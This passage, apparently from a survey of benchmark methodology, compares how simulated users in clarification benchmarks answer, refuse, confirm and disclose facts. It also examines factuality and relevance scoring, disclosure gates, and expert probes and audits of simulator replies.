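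A simulated user can also reveal too much in answer to a narrow question. In a sample conversation from ATPO, an eight-month-old boy has repeated infections, and the assistant asks whether he has had any imaging, such as a chest X-ray. The user replies that an X-ray shows no lung disease and an absent thymic shadow, the finding that points to the diagnosis. MultiVerse's user must answer a yes-or-no question with only yes or no, so the assistant would have needed a second question to learn the result. ATPO's rule is closer to how a parent would reply. MultiVerse's is stricter about what the assistant gets credit for finding, but it lengthens every conversation and may penalize an assistant for how it phrases a question.

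### Several questions at once

VagueBench and AskToAct differ most clearly in how their simulated users handle messages that contain more than one question. VagueBench's user answers every part that matches a hidden item, while AskToAct's user replies, "I cannot answer multiple questions at once. Please ask one question at a time." AskToAct's user checks for multiple questions before anything else, so an assistant that asks for two available details gets neither.

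The VagueBench rule follows from its efficiency score, which is the number of hidden items recovered divided by the number of turns spent asking. If the user answered only one part of each message, the score would understate the assistant's efficiency. In the Palo Alto restaurant case, the user has five hidden items: the kind of help they want, the area, the occasion, the budget and the private room. An assistant scores 5 if it asks about all five in one message and 1 if it asks about them one at a time. With AskToAct's user, the single message would recover nothing and waste a round, while asking one at a time would recover all five.

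VagueBench therefore rewards an assistant for asking its questions together in one message, while AskToAct rewards it for asking them one at a time. Either could suit real people. Someone choosing a restaurant would probably rather fill in one list than answer five messages, whereas a frightened patient may lose track after the second question. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* capped the immediate reward for any one question when training its own assistant, but its efficiency score has no such cap.

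The AskToAct rule also partly tests whether the assistant follows instructions, because Zhang and colleagues tell it in advance to ask one question at a time. An assistant that had not been told would lose a turn before learning the rule from the wording of the refusal.

MultiVerse uses a more moderate rule. Its user answers everything the assistant explicitly requests but never adds related details, so an assistant that asks who should receive a message gets a name without an email address. In one task, a bakery needs to record a customer's extra order, and only the user knows the quantities. When the assistant asks how many of each item to enter, the user replies, "6 bread rolls and 24 croissants." Under AskToAct's rule, the user might well have refused to answer this sensible question.

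If an interviewer asks about two requirements at once, such as the search box and the report format, the simulated client in ReqElicitGym will probably answer about only one, though no written rule requires this. A language model acting as evaluator identifies which remaining requirement the question targets, and its output has room for only one. The simulated client receives that requirement and writes the reply.

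Because of these differences, an assistant could rank differently from one benchmark to another even if its judgment about what to ask stayed the same. Swapping the model that plays the user would not reveal this. Cao and colleagues replaced their simulated patient, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a 70-billion-parameter model from another company, and their trained assistants' accuracy changed little. This suggests the assistants had not adapted to one model's phrasing, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform with a user that followed different rules.

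### Requests for the answer or the instructions

In the case of the boy with infections, the assistant is given four possible diagnoses and can ask up to seven questions. It could ask about each option in turn, such as whether the boy has HIV or adenosine deaminase deficiency. A "yes" to the right option would end the test, and the assistant would get credit for the simulator's diagnosis.

ATPO's rules prevent this by forbidding the patient to analyze, infer, use outside knowledge, or draw any conclusion that the facts do not explicitly state. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the patient must give the fixed refusal, even when the listed facts make it nearly certain. The same rule suits a legal client, who should be able to say what happened but not whether it amounts to negligence.

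The assistant may also ask for the simulated user's instructions. Zheng and colleagues count revealing them as a failure, under the same criterion as disclosing information too early. General refusal rules handle this request fairly well, since no fact on the list answers it. VagueBench's user would give a stock reply such as "I haven't thought about that", which is odd but harmless.

Jin and colleagues' client cannot recite its whole list, because its prompt contains only the conversation so far, a note on whether the question is relevant, and the one relevant requirement. This is similar to the two-call arrangement for the homeowner's case.

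### Leading questions

GPT-3.5, playing a patient for MediQ, once accepted a doctor's suggestion that it had diabetes. Zheng and colleagues call this fault "Ungrounded Confirm". A simulator fails their criterion if it says "yes" or "that's right" when the assistant proposes a detail that is wrong or absent from the scenario.

The simulated user should not agree with a suggestion that its fact list does not support. If it agrees too easily, the test rewards guessing aloud over asking open questions, and an assistant that forms a wrong theory early can keep asking for agreement and may reach the wrong conclusion with the patient's apparent support. When the list supports a suggestion, the user should confirm it, because checking one's understanding is good practice.

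MultiVerse's rules are looser. The user may confirm an action when asked, unless the action obviously conflicts with its goal. In the bakery task, the tracker has a column for whether the customer has paid a deposit, but neither the request nor the user's hidden information includes this detail. If the assistant asked, "Shall I mark the deposit as paid?", the user could agree, which Zheng and colleagues' criterion would count as a fault. Agreeing would do no harm here, because the scoring accepts either entry, but it could mislead an assistant in tasks where the detail mattered.

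Yang and colleagues also limit when the user may correct a mistake. The assistant must have named a specific value that contradicts the user's goal, the user must not have already stated the right one, and the action must not yet be complete. If the assistant says it is booking a meeting for 30 minutes and the user wants an hour, the user may reply, "Actually, make it 1 hour." If the assistant says it has booked the meeting, the user normally says "Okay". Even after completion, the user may still ask for a change to something easily repaired, such as a draft. Like a real customer, the user sees only the assistant's messages and must judge from them whether the action is finished.

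This correction rule sensibly rewards assistants for announcing their plans before acting. But an assistant can also learn a hidden fact without asking for it, by stating a wrong guess.

Assistants that guess without asking the user rarely succeed. Yang and colleagues ran 18,000 attempts at tasks that depended on the user's information, and 248 succeeded without any reply from the user. In 171 of these, the assistant could see the possible values in the services but nothing showing which one the user wanted, and it happened to pick the right one. No refusal rule can prevent lucky guesses, so the hidden facts should be ones that an assistant could not easily guess.

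### Repeated questions

When an assistant asks again for a value it already has, VagueBench's user either says "I mentioned that earlier" or repeats the value, and the assistant earns no further credit. MultiVerse's user does not state a value twice, even on request. It also stays silent if the assistant contradicts something the user has already said, because the character is meant to be too lazy to repeat itself.

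Refusing to answer repeated questions rewards an assistant for keeping track of the conversation and stops it from using up turns on safe questions. The argument against refusing outright is that professionals repeat questions on purpose. A lawyer may ask for a date twice to see whether the client gives the same one, and a doctor may read back a dose. Giving the same fact again without credit, as VagueBench allows, removes the incentive to repeat questions but still lets a careful assistant check an answer. If the user refuses outright, an assistant that is briefly confused can't correct its mistake, which seems a heavy penalty unless the test is specifically about memory.

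ReqElicitGym may have a subtler problem. Its evaluator compares each question with the requirements that remain undisclosed, so it may mark a question about a disclosed requirement as irrelevant. The client is instructed to answer irrelevant questions by saying that it does not care. A client that has already asked for reports in PDF could then say that it does not care about the format. The client sees the whole conversation, which should usually prevent this, but the instruction still conflicts with the client's earlier request.

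### The rules applied to the tree dispute

The illustrative replies below use the homeowner's finer list and follow the more permissive rule where the benchmarks disagree, because the aim is to test what a lawyer would think to ask.

| Question to the homeowner | Permitted reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How old are the trees? | "I don't know." | The list does not give their age. |
| Tell me everything about the dispute. | "What do you need to know?" | The question does not identify any particular fact. |
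| What have the roots damaged, and has an expert looked at it? | "They cracked my driveway and damaged the stormwater pipes. There's an arborist's report that blames the roots." | Each part matches facts on the list. AskToAct's user would refuse both parts. |
| Is this a section 9 case? | "I don't know. I was hoping you could tell me." | The answer is a legal conclusion, and the client does not have it. |
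| What instructions were you given? | "I'm not sure what you mean. I'm asking about my neighbour's trees." | The instructions are not part of the case. |
| The roots have got into your foundations too, haven't they? | "I don't know about the foundations." | The list neither supports nor denies this, so "yes" and "no" would both be inventions. |
| So your neighbour ignored your letter? | "I wrote in March and got no reply." | The list records no reply. It does not say that the neighbour read the letter. |
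| What did the arborist say, again? | "The report blames the roots." | The client repeats the same fact, and the assistant earns no new credit. |

The reply about the letter shows why a simulated user should sometimes restate a fact instead of answering "yes". A "yes" would confirm, without evidence, that the neighbour "ignored" the letter, which could matter in court.

### People who volunteer, ramble or hold back

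Real homeowners don't follow the rules in this table. Many would describe the cracked driveway, the quote and the neighbour's manners before the lawyer asked anything. Others would leave out an embarrassing detail, such as having cut the roots themselves, until they trusted the lawyer. Designers who accept this objection have tried varying the simulated user's manner, writing each user's habits into the case, or making disclosure depend on how the assistant behaves.

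In the hardest version of Zhang and colleagues' test, each simulated user has one of six personalities, from "an enthusiastic supporter" to "an easily irritated responder". The personalities mostly change the user's tone and leave the refusal rules the same, so a user who has the answer to a single question is still supposed to give it. When asked for a name, the skeptic gives it but asks why it matters, the jokester gives a false one before the true one, and the reluctant collaborator tries to skip the question. The personalities seem to have made the task slightly harder for most assistants. Compared with the next hardest version, 13 of the 18 assistants recovered a smaller share of the missing details, though 12 of those 13 lost fewer than six percentage points. The other five did better.

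ARGUS stores a communication policy for each customer along with the facts. The sample customer's policy is to put all requests into a single turn if possible, so volunteering information is correct behaviour for that customer, and the evaluator can check for it. Some preferences also have conditions. The sample customer wants a clicky, full-size, backlit keyboard but will give up the backlight if the assistant reports that no such keyboard exists. Revealing this compromise earlier would be a fault because it would make the assistant's job easier. Conditional preferences suit negotiation better than a plain list, because what people will settle for often depends on what they have just heard.

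Neither approach makes the user's openness depend on how the assistant treats them. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* uses a disclosure gate designed to do that. It tests companion agents, chatbots that offer emotional support, whose users have painful things to say as well as facts.

Every item on the user's list has a depth: surface facts, feelings, or deep vulnerabilities. A number from 0 to 4 records how far the assistant has earned the user's trust, and it sets the deepest kind of item that the user may disclose. After each of the assistant's messages, the number changes according to how a model classifies the message:

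- An accurate acknowledgement of the user's feelings raises the level to at least 2.
- Keeping this up for two or more exchanges raises it to 3, but only from 2 or above.
- Responding well to a disclosed feeling, without avoiding it or lecturing, raises it to 4, but only from 3 or above.
- Rushed advice leaves the level where it is but resets the count of supportive turns.
- Judging the user, lecturing, or touching on a subject known to upset them lowers the level by one.
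- A bland reply lowers any level above 1 to 1.

If the assistant reaches level 3 and then lectures the user, the level falls to 2, and the assistant needs two more successful steps to reach level 4, where the deepest items become available. The user also becomes guarded about the item they were about to disclose, and may stay guarded after the level recovers. Even at the required level, the user may withhold an item, and they never disclose some items.

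The rule for bland replies is harder to defend. From level 3, a bland reply sets the assistant back two levels and a lecture only one, although the lecture also leaves the user guarded. That may suit an emotional support chatbot. But a lawyer has to ask for dates, addresses and amounts, and a client who lost confidence after each neutral question would be less realistic than one who answered everything. The paper argues that the basic parts of the gate, including the ordered levels and the retreat after a breach of trust, could work outside companionship. A legal or medical version would at least need its own rules for what earns and loses trust.

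The gate's designers trained their simulators on a mixture of real and synthetic conversations. When they left out the synthetic ones, the gated behaviour almost entirely disappeared. The real human–chatbot logs could not have taught it well, because raters judged the companion's behaviour good in only 2.28% of the rated conversations. In the synthetic conversations, the same user meets both good and bad companions, so the model can learn how the companion's behaviour should affect disclosure.

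The main ablation removed only the training examples' statements of which gate each item was behind and what the gates meant. The researchers then used the resulting simulator to score 12 companion systems in conversations with 100 personas each. The ranking of the systems changed more than it did when they reran the original simulator with a different random seed, but the scores of individual systems showed no detectable change. When they replaced the trained simulator with GPT-5.1 prompted to play the user, the ranking barely changed, but every system's score rose, so scores from the two simulators were not comparable.

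These results show that the gate changes which companion comes out ahead, but not that the gated ranking is right, meaning that people open up to companions in the order the gate predicts. The ranking was checked against the leaderboard of an existing benchmark that uses the same gated simulator, so the released simulator's correlation of 0.993 with that leaderboard mainly shows that its results are reproducible.

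The same paper describes two other forms of gate. A virtual patient that Chen and colleagues described in 2026 does not retreat when the assistant behaves badly. A design by Sabour and colleagues recalculates the gate at every turn, so the gate can close again without a special rule for breaches of trust.

All of these designs make a failed conversation harder to interpret. When a fact stays hidden with a plain list, an evaluator can look for the question the assistant should have asked. With a gate, the assistant may have asked the right question and been refused because a model classified its previous message as bland. Running each case both with a plain list and with the gate would help. A fact that the assistant obtains only from the plain user suggests a problem with its manner, while a fact it obtains from neither suggests a problem with its questions.

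## Scoring factuality and relevance automatically

A model playing the user may not follow its fact list and refusal rules. Large benchmarks produce too many conversations for people to read, so evaluators score the simulated user with software. MediQ proposed two scores for this in 2024. Factuality is the share of the simulated patient's statements that the record supports, and relevance is how well a reply answers the question. Later benchmarks use versions of both, often with the same names but different definitions.

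### The two formulas

To measure factuality, Li and colleagues split each reply into atomic statements and look for each statement in the patient's record. For a case C and the set R of replies that the simulated patient gives about it, the score is:

factuality(R, C) = (1/|R|) Σ_i [ (1/|r_i|) Σ_j I(r_i^j, C) ]

Here r_i is one reply, |r_i| is the number of statements in it, and r_i^j is one of those statements. I equals 1 if at least one fact in C matches the statement and 0 otherwise. The inner sum gives the share of statements in a reply that match a fact in C, and the outer sum averages those shares over the case. The published figure is the average of these case scores over all patients.

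The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. For third-person replies, the software converts both sentences to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and counts a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. Identical sentences have a similarity of 1, and less similar ones score lower. For first-person replies, GPT-4 decides whether the two sentences are consistent, because the facts on the list are in the third person.

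Relevance is harder to measure because nobody has written down the right answer to each question an assistant might ask. Li and colleagues therefore rephrase each fact as a question, so that "Patient is not on any medications" could become "Are you taking any medications?" They then put the question to the simulated patient and compare the reply with the original fact.

They define this comparison in two ways. In the main text, relevance is the average embedding similarity between the reply and the fact. In the appendix, it is a share of statements:

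relevance = (1/|R|) Σ_i [ (1/|r_i|) Σ_j I(r_i^j, F_i) ]

This is the factuality formula with F_i, the set of facts that answer question i, in place of the whole record.

### Scoring one reply from the homeowner

Suppose the assistant asks the homeowner what the arborist's report says about the damage. The simulated client replies, "It blames the roots of next door's eucalyptus trees. My plumber wants $6,400 to replace the pipes, and he pulled roots out of them." The reply contains three statements.

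| Statement | Match on the finer fact list | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| An arborist's report blames the neighbour's eucalyptus roots for the damage. | k_2c | Yes |
| A plumber has quoted $6,400 to replace the pipes. | k_5 | No |
| The plumber pulled roots out of the pipes. | None | No |

The list supports two of the three statements, so factuality is 2/3, or 67%. Only one statement answers the question, so relevance by the appendix formula is 1/3, or 33%. The main-text definition needs an embedding model, but the reply repeats much of k_2c, so the similarity could plausibly be about 0.7. The same reply could therefore score 33% or about 70% for relevance, depending on the definition used.

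Suppose the assistant then asks whether the trees have hurt anyone, and the client says they have not. That reply has one statement, which matches k_6, so it scores 100%. Factuality for the two replies is the average of 67% and 100%, or 83%, although the list supports only three of the four statements (75%). Because short and long replies count equally, a simulated user that invents things mainly in long replies will score higher than the share of its statements that the list supports.

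### MediQ's reliability experiment

In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 played the patient in all three designs. Direct answers freely from the record, Instruct adds rules, and Fact-Select picks from the numbered list. To test factuality, Li and colleagues sampled 1,272 cases from MediQ conversations, with questions from several different assistants. To test relevance, they used the 1,272 records in the development set of MedQA, the collection of medical exam questions behind the benchmark. Annotators also compared the designs by hand.

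| Design | Factuality (%) | Relevance (%) | Win rate in manual comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9 | 75.5 | 36.1 |
| Instruct | 62.8 | 78.6 | 37.4 |
| Fact-Select | 89.1 | 79.9 | 63.8 |

The paper also gives Fact-Select's gains over Direct as 0.33 for factuality and 0.04 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 33.2 and 4.4 percentage points in the table. Compared with Instruct, Fact-Select gained 26.3 points in factuality but only 1.3 in relevance. Its advantage is therefore almost entirely in factuality.

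Li and colleagues attribute Instruct's low factuality to the model drawing inferences instead of reciting facts. They attribute Direct's to one-word replies as well as inventions. For example, when asked about recent nausea, the Direct patient said "Yes", although the nausea had subsided according to the record. They describe such replies as factually correct but too uninformative to help a doctor. However, "Yes" resembles no sentence in the record, so a similarity test would give it 0, the same score as the patient's invented insulin treatment.

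Part of the gap in factuality may therefore reflect how closely a reply resembles an entry on the list. Fact-Select copies entries, which gives it an advantage here. Direct and Instruct answer from the original paragraph, so they can also lose marks for including details that were lost when the record was split. For example, the simulated woman with insomnia might get no credit for correctly explaining her weight loss, because the list leaves out the reason.

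The manual comparison avoids most of this problem. For each of 500 questions, annotators saw the patient's record and replies from two of the designs, then chose the reply that was more factually correct and left nothing out, or declared a tie. Fact-Select won far more often than the other two, which is good evidence that it was the best of the three. The comparison is a little unfair to Direct, because annotators were told to mark down yes-or-no replies.

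This annotation mostly validates Li and colleagues' choice of design, although they present it as validation of their metrics. To check the metrics, they would need annotators to label individual statements as supported or unsupported, then compare those labels with the software's. Without that check, we can't tell whether 89.1% is too high or too low. The manual comparison also disagrees somewhat with the scores for the two weaker designs. Instruct scores 6.9 points above Direct on factuality, but the annotators preferred them almost equally.

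### True statements can still spoil the test

Factuality measures whether the statements in a reply are on the fact list, regardless of whether the assistant asked for them. Suppose the assistant asks only whether the trees have hurt anyone, and the homeowner replies, "No, nobody. But I wrote to my neighbour in March and got no reply, a plumber has quoted $6,400, and an arborist's report blames the roots." All four statements are on the list, so the reply scores 100%, even though it reveals three hidden facts.

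The appendix version of relevance would give this reply 25%, which is a useful warning. However, Li and colleagues calculate relevance only on the questions they made from the fact list, not on the questions that assistants ask in conversation, so a simulated user could pass the relevance test and still volunteer facts in a later conversation. The score also doesn't distinguish leaked facts from invented ones, since a reply with one correct answer and one extra statement gets 50% whether the extra statement is true or made up.

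A better measure would list the facts the simulated user may reveal in answer to each question and count any other hidden facts in the reply. Zhang and colleagues had legal experts do this for a sample of LexPilot's cases. The experts agreed on the permitted disclosures before the simulated client replied, then scored over-disclosure separately from factual errors. They also wrote down the minimum sufficient answer, to identify replies that gave only part of what the lawyer asked for.

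*Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a medical language model and its simulated patients, uses a cheaper alternative. A Fact Score measures whether the patient keeps to its record, and a Privacy Score gives the share of turns in which the patient avoids disclosing non-essential personal information unrelated to the doctor's inquiry. The Privacy Score would catch a patient who volunteers details of their divorce during a consultation about a rash. It may miss a patient who volunteers the symptom that settles the diagnosis, because that symptom is related to the inquiry. This second leak does more damage to a test of the doctor's questioning. The score also counts turns, so a turn that reveals three unnecessary details lowers it no more than a turn that reveals one.

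Some true statements should not come from the user. The man in intensive care would score 100% on factuality for reporting his own wedge pressure. In preparing its cases, *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) separates what patients report from what clinicians discover, and it uses this division to determine what the simulated patient may disclose. An evaluator could use the same division to check the patient's replies only against the patient's part of the record.

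### When the right answer is "I don't know"

A correct refusal contains no fact from the record, and neither formula accounts for this. If the software treats "The patient cannot answer this question" as a statement, it will find no matching fact and score the reply 0. If it finds no statement, the formula divides by zero. A simulated patient that copied every fact perfectly and correctly refused one question in ten could score 90% on factuality, so correct refusals may explain some of the 10.9 points that Fact-Select lost.

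If an evaluator applied the appendix's relevance formula to real conversations, F_i would also be empty for any question that the record does not answer. Every possible reply would then score 0, so an honest "I don't know" would do no better than an invented family history. The main-text version could even give the invention a higher score if the evaluator compared each reply with the nearest fact on the list, because an invented illness looks more like a medical record than a refusal does.

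MediQ's own relevance test avoids this problem because every question comes from a fact on the list, so any refusal is a mistake and should lower the score. But the test cannot show whether the simulated user refuses when it should. A user that always answered, making something up when its list had no answer, could get full marks. Its inventions would show up only in the factuality score, where the questions come from assistants and some have no answer in the record.

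The generated questions are also unusually easy. Each one asks for a single thing, makes sense without the earlier conversation, and probably shares several words with the fact it came from. An assistant is more likely to ask something like "And has that got worse?", which a simulated user can answer only if it knows what "that" refers to. A stronger test would include questions from real conversations and everyday rephrasings of some of the generated ones.

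To test refusals, an evaluator can remove a fact from the list, along with anything that implies it, and ask the same question again. The correct reply is then "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues included such a condition in their expert probes. If k_5 is removed from the homeowner's list, the simulated user should say it doesn't know what the repairs will cost, and any dollar figure would be made up.

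Automatic judges can also give credit for refusals. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o check their simulated patient against its fact list. They instructed it to accept a refusal if the question was unrelated to the listed facts, and to mark the patient down only for failing to answer a question that the facts clearly covered. Zheng and colleagues score inventing information and withholding it under separate criteria. This is better because an evaluator can see which of the two mistakes the simulator makes.

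### Similar sentences with opposite meanings

One fact on the list for the woman with insomnia is "Patient denies thoughts of suicide or death." If the simulated patient said that she did have such thoughts, her sentence would share nearly all its words with the fact it contradicts. The two embeddings could well be similar enough to pass the 0.8 threshold, and the software would then record her false statement as supported. The reply would also score well on relevance because it is about the right subject.

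Small changes to dates and amounts carry the same risk. A homeowner who misstates the plumber's quote as $4,600, or the month the letter went out as May, gives the assistant a wrong fact in a sentence that closely resembles the right one. Conversely, a faithful paraphrase in everyday language may fall below the threshold. Li and colleagues report only overall scores for each design, so their results do not show how often either error occurred.

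A better measure would have a model read the statement alongside the record and decide whether the record supports it, contradicts it or does not mention it. GPT-4's check of first-person replies does part of this, but it gives only a yes or no answer. Separating contradicted statements from unmentioned ones helps an evaluator fix the simulator, because contradictions suggest that the simulator is misreading its list, while unmentioned details suggest that it is filling gaps. Zheng and colleagues use even finer categories, with separate criteria for inventing details, mixing up two items' attributes, and agreeing to an unsupported suggestion.

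*TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations, shows why statements about things the case record doesn't mention need their own count. Its factual accuracy score covers only statements that an evaluator can compare with the record. This is a sensible way to catch a patient who gets a recorded date wrong without penalising small talk. But if the patient invents a brother with epilepsy and the record doesn't mention siblings, the score may not count the invention. The benchmark's simulated patient, played by Gemini-3.8-Flash, has high factual accuracy by this measure, but it could still be inventing a fair amount that the record doesn't cover.

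### How the figures have moved since 2024

Reported error rates have fallen considerably. In MediQ, an average of 10.9% of each Fact-Select reply lacked support in the record. In 2026, Cao and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 1.2% with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B as the patient. They also reported 100% accuracy in following instructions and rejecting irrelevant questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, human experts also found low rates of factual error in LexPilot's client.

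The two automatic figures measure different things, though, because GPT-4o gives one verdict per conversation and MediQ averages over replies. The newer figure is more impressive, since a single invented detail fails a whole conversation. If every conversation had seven questions and each failed conversation contained a single invention, only about 0.17% of replies would contain an invention. But GPT-4o also gives credit for correct refusals and can recognise a true statement in unfamiliar wording, so some of the improvement probably comes from better scoring rather than a better simulated patient.

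Cao and colleagues' check tests whether the patient answered the questions it could answer and whether it made anything up, but not whether it said too much. A patient that recited its entire fact list in every reply would pass. Their 100% result is therefore good evidence that the patient does not withhold facts, but almost no evidence about whether it discloses them too early.

Methods for scoring relevance have changed more than methods for scoring factuality. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) builds simulated patients for the practical exams in which medical students interview a patient. To score relevance, it replaces embedding similarity with a language model that reads the conversation and rates the patient's replies from 1 to 5, with a short explanation and examples. This judge can interpret follow-up questions and accept a sensible refusal.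 However, it gives a single rating for whether the replies fit both the doctor's questions and the patient's record, so a 3 could mean that the patient went off topic or that it answered the question with invented facts.

TeleMedBench instead measures whether the conversation completes the tasks planned for the patient. The conversation must include a substantive answer to a question, not just a mention of its topic, and the patient must take part. This avoids rewarding replies that merely sound similar to the expected one. The score also depends on how the doctor responds, so a low score does not necessarily mean the simulator is bad. In MAQuE, Gong and colleagues use "relevance" for how pertinent the assistant's questions are to the patient's facts, not for any quality of the patient.

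Some benchmarks use neither score. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has physicians judge whether each patient turn agrees with the source record. *INFOGATHERER* evaluates only the assistant's success rate and the number of turns, so its results cannot be used to distinguish the assistant's mistakes from the simulated client's.

The scores also depend on the personality that the simulated user plays. The Baichuan-M2 researchers found that giving DeepSeek-V3 psychological information about the patient significantly lowered its Fact Score and Privacy Score. Simulated patients that scored higher for consistent personality and social background tended to do worse on both measures. The researchers report that their own simulator became more lifelike while both scores stayed stable, so the trade-off seems avoidable. But an evaluator who validates a plain patient and then adds anxiety, confusion or a talkative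 manner should run the checks again, because the earlier scores may no longer apply.

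## Expert probes and audits of replies

Automatic scores can show whether the statements in a reply are on the fact list, but most cannot show whether the assistant's question called for those statements. People who know the subject can judge both. Evaluators either have experts ask the simulated user prepared questions or have readers check its past conversations with assistants.

### Four conditions for one hidden fact

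Zhang and colleagues tested LexPilot's simulated client with prepared questions, or probes. They drew 72 cases at random, two for each of the benchmark's 36 kinds of dispute, and used the same model, prompt and settings as in the main experiments. For each case, two legal experts wrote three questions about one fact that the client knew and had not yet mentioned. A fourth condition repeated the most direct question when the fact was no longer in the client's input.

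In the cornstalk dispute, for example, the man and the woman signed a document in front of the police, and the hidden fact is that the document gave the woman the man's cornstalks. The questions in the table are illustrative, and the percentages come from the experts' verdicts on the 72 replies in each condition. A reply counted as proper in A and B if it gave the fact in full, and in D if the client admitted not knowing.

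| Condition | Illustrative question | Proper reply | Disclosed too much | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct | Did the document say who gets the cornstalks? | 94.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| B: indirect | When the police sorted it out, what was each of you supposed to end up with? | 91.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| C: legal topic only | Could a settlement affect your claim? | Not scored | 5.6% | 1.4% |
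| D: fact removed | The same question as in A | 93.1% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The direct question checks that the client can produce the fact. The indirect question is about the same fact but uses everyday language, so a client that answers only the direct version is probably matching words rather than meaning. The question about the legal topic is not about any particular fact, and a client that answers it by reciting the document's terms would reward an assistant for knowing legal vocabulary. Removing the fact shows whether the client invents an answer when it has none.

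The conditions are useful together because they catch opposite failures. A simulated client that always refused to answer would fail the direct question, and one that recited everything it knew would reveal the fact when the assistant only mentioned settlements.

The experts removed the fact and anything that implied it, and checked that the earlier conversation did not reveal it. In the cornstalk case, the test would be invalid if a line remained about the woman having come to collect what the agreement promised her.

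The experts set the minimum sufficient answers and the permitted disclosures from the questions alone, before the client replied, and the client never saw these limits. This kept a fluent reply from influencing their judgment of what the client should disclose. If the client adds that he still has the woman's sheep, for example, a reader who sees the reply first may decide that this was helpful context. The limits were also independent of the language model that scores the assistants' questions, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to check as well.

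The client gave a sufficient answer to 68 of the 72 direct questions and 66 of the indirect ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8.3 points worse on indirect questions to 2.8 points better. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest weakness with everyday phrasing, which would put an assistant that speaks plainly to its clients at a disadvantage. Across all 288 replies, the experts found 11 that disclosed too much and seven with factual errors. Three of the seven errors came after the relevant fact was no longer available, when one would expect inventions, but that is too few to show a pattern.

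Both experts marked the shuffled replies independently before settling their differences. They agreed on 93.1% of verdicts about whether the reply was proper, 89.6% about over-disclosure and 97.2% about factual errors. The over-disclosure figure is weaker than it looks. Although the limits on disclosure were written down, the experts disagreed on about 30 of the 288 replies, and only 11 counted as over-disclosure after discussion. At least 19 replies that one expert had flagged must therefore have passed. Counting every reply that either expert flagged would raise the over-disclosure rate from 3.8% to at least 10.4%.

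Zhang and colleagues also used the probes to check one of LexPilot's scores, for which a language model judges whether an assistant's question targets the missing detail, without considering the client's reply. The model accepted 136 of the 144 direct and indirect questions but only four of the 72 that just named a legal topic, so it can distinguish useful questions from vague ones. But ten of the 136 accepted questions (7.4%) drew a reply that was insufficient, disclosed too much or contained an error. An assistant can therefore get credit for a good question and still lack the fact when it predicts the verdict. This probably affects all assistants about equally, in which case it matters more for their absolute scores than for their ranking.

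### Errors in ordinary conversations

Probes cover only the questions the experts thought to write. To see how simulated users behave in the conversations that produce a benchmark's scores, someone has to read those conversations.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, audited the replies of simulated customers in three domains. The retail and airline domains came from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, and their customers worked from written instructions alone. In the new telecom domain, the customer also has a simulated phone and can, for example, check the signal or reseat the SIM card. The customer's statements about the phone should match the phone's readings. GPT-4.1 played both customer and assistant, and two annotators read each conversation turn by turn, looking for breaches of the guidelines or the customer's instructions, misuse of the phone, and unnatural replies.

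They found errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 20 of 50 retail conversations (40%) and eight of 50 telecom conversations (16%). They called an error critical if it prevented the assistant from completing the task. They found 13 critical errors in airline, six in retail and three in telecom, although one caption in the paper wrongly lists none for telecom.

Critical errors by the simulated customer directly distort the assistant's score. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks. If the audited conversations are typical, the customer made 12% of the tasks impossible, which would account for nearly half of GPT-4.1's failures.

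Many of the other errors were harmless. Of the 67 errors in the two older domains, 30 broke rules about the form of the conversation, such as whose turn it was. Without these, 28 airline conversations and nine retail ones still had a fault. Most of the critical errors came from customers that left out a condition or ended the conversation too early. One airline customer had instructions to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable. When the assistant reported that it was unavailable, the customer told it to look for other flights.

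In all eight telecom errors, the customer ended the conversation as if the transfer to a human agent had happened, before the assistant had made it. Barres and colleagues credit the lower error rate to the phone and the narrow set of actions it allows. The annotators found no invented or misstated details in telecom and 15 in the airline domain, which supports this explanation. However, the telecom customers' instructions also seem simpler, with fewer conditions to forget. Telecom had three critical errors and retail had six, in 50 conversations each, but this gap is too small to mean much.

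The error types reported for τ²-bench do not include premature disclosure, even though the guidelines told the simulated customer to wait until the assistant asked for information. UserProxyBench's simulated customers did disclose information too early. The τ²-bench figures are therefore useful for judging whether a customer sabotages a task, but of little use for judging whether it makes the assistant's questioning look better than it is.

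### Narrower jobs and second drafts

Yang and colleagues cite these error rates as a reason to restrict what simulated users do. The simulated user in MultiVerse only clarifies the request, and human reviewers found that it followed its guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. The sample covered ten models and five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Given the sample size, the true rate of breaches could plausibly lie between 0.6% and 8.5%.

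Even the upper end is far below 40%, but the simulated user also has much less to do. MultiVerse's tasks have a median of one hidden item each, so most conversations give the user few chances to go wrong. The reviewers also applied MultiVerse's own guidelines, which allow a user to approve an action that its information does not mention. A reviewer with stricter rules about unsupported agreement might have passed fewer conversations.

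King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, kept a broader role for the user and added a check on each reply. Their simulated user asks a coding assistant to fix a software problem, and is given the full text of a real issue about it from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model playing the user drafts each reply, then checks it for invented details and broken rules, such as a claim to have run code, which this user cannot do. If it finds a fault, the draft is revised with a further prompt before the assistant sees it.

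Annotators marked 120 dialogues on three yes-or-no criteria: whether the user was faithful to the issue, whether it pursued its goal, and whether it respected the limits on what it could do. With the revision step, 97.5% of dialogues met all three, against 82.5% without it. Respect for the limits improved most, from 87.5% to 99.2% of dialogues.

Without revision, 15.9% of replies and 17.5% of dialogues had a fault. If the faults had fallen at random, dialogues with several replies would have contained one much more often, so most faults must have come from a small number of dialogues. This may be why the revision step helps so much. A simulated user that has claimed to run the code will probably go on to discuss the results, so catching the first claim prevents several later ones.

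Here too, no criterion covers whether the simulated user says too much. It has the whole issue in its prompt, and only a limit on reply length would stop it from pasting most of the text into its first reply.

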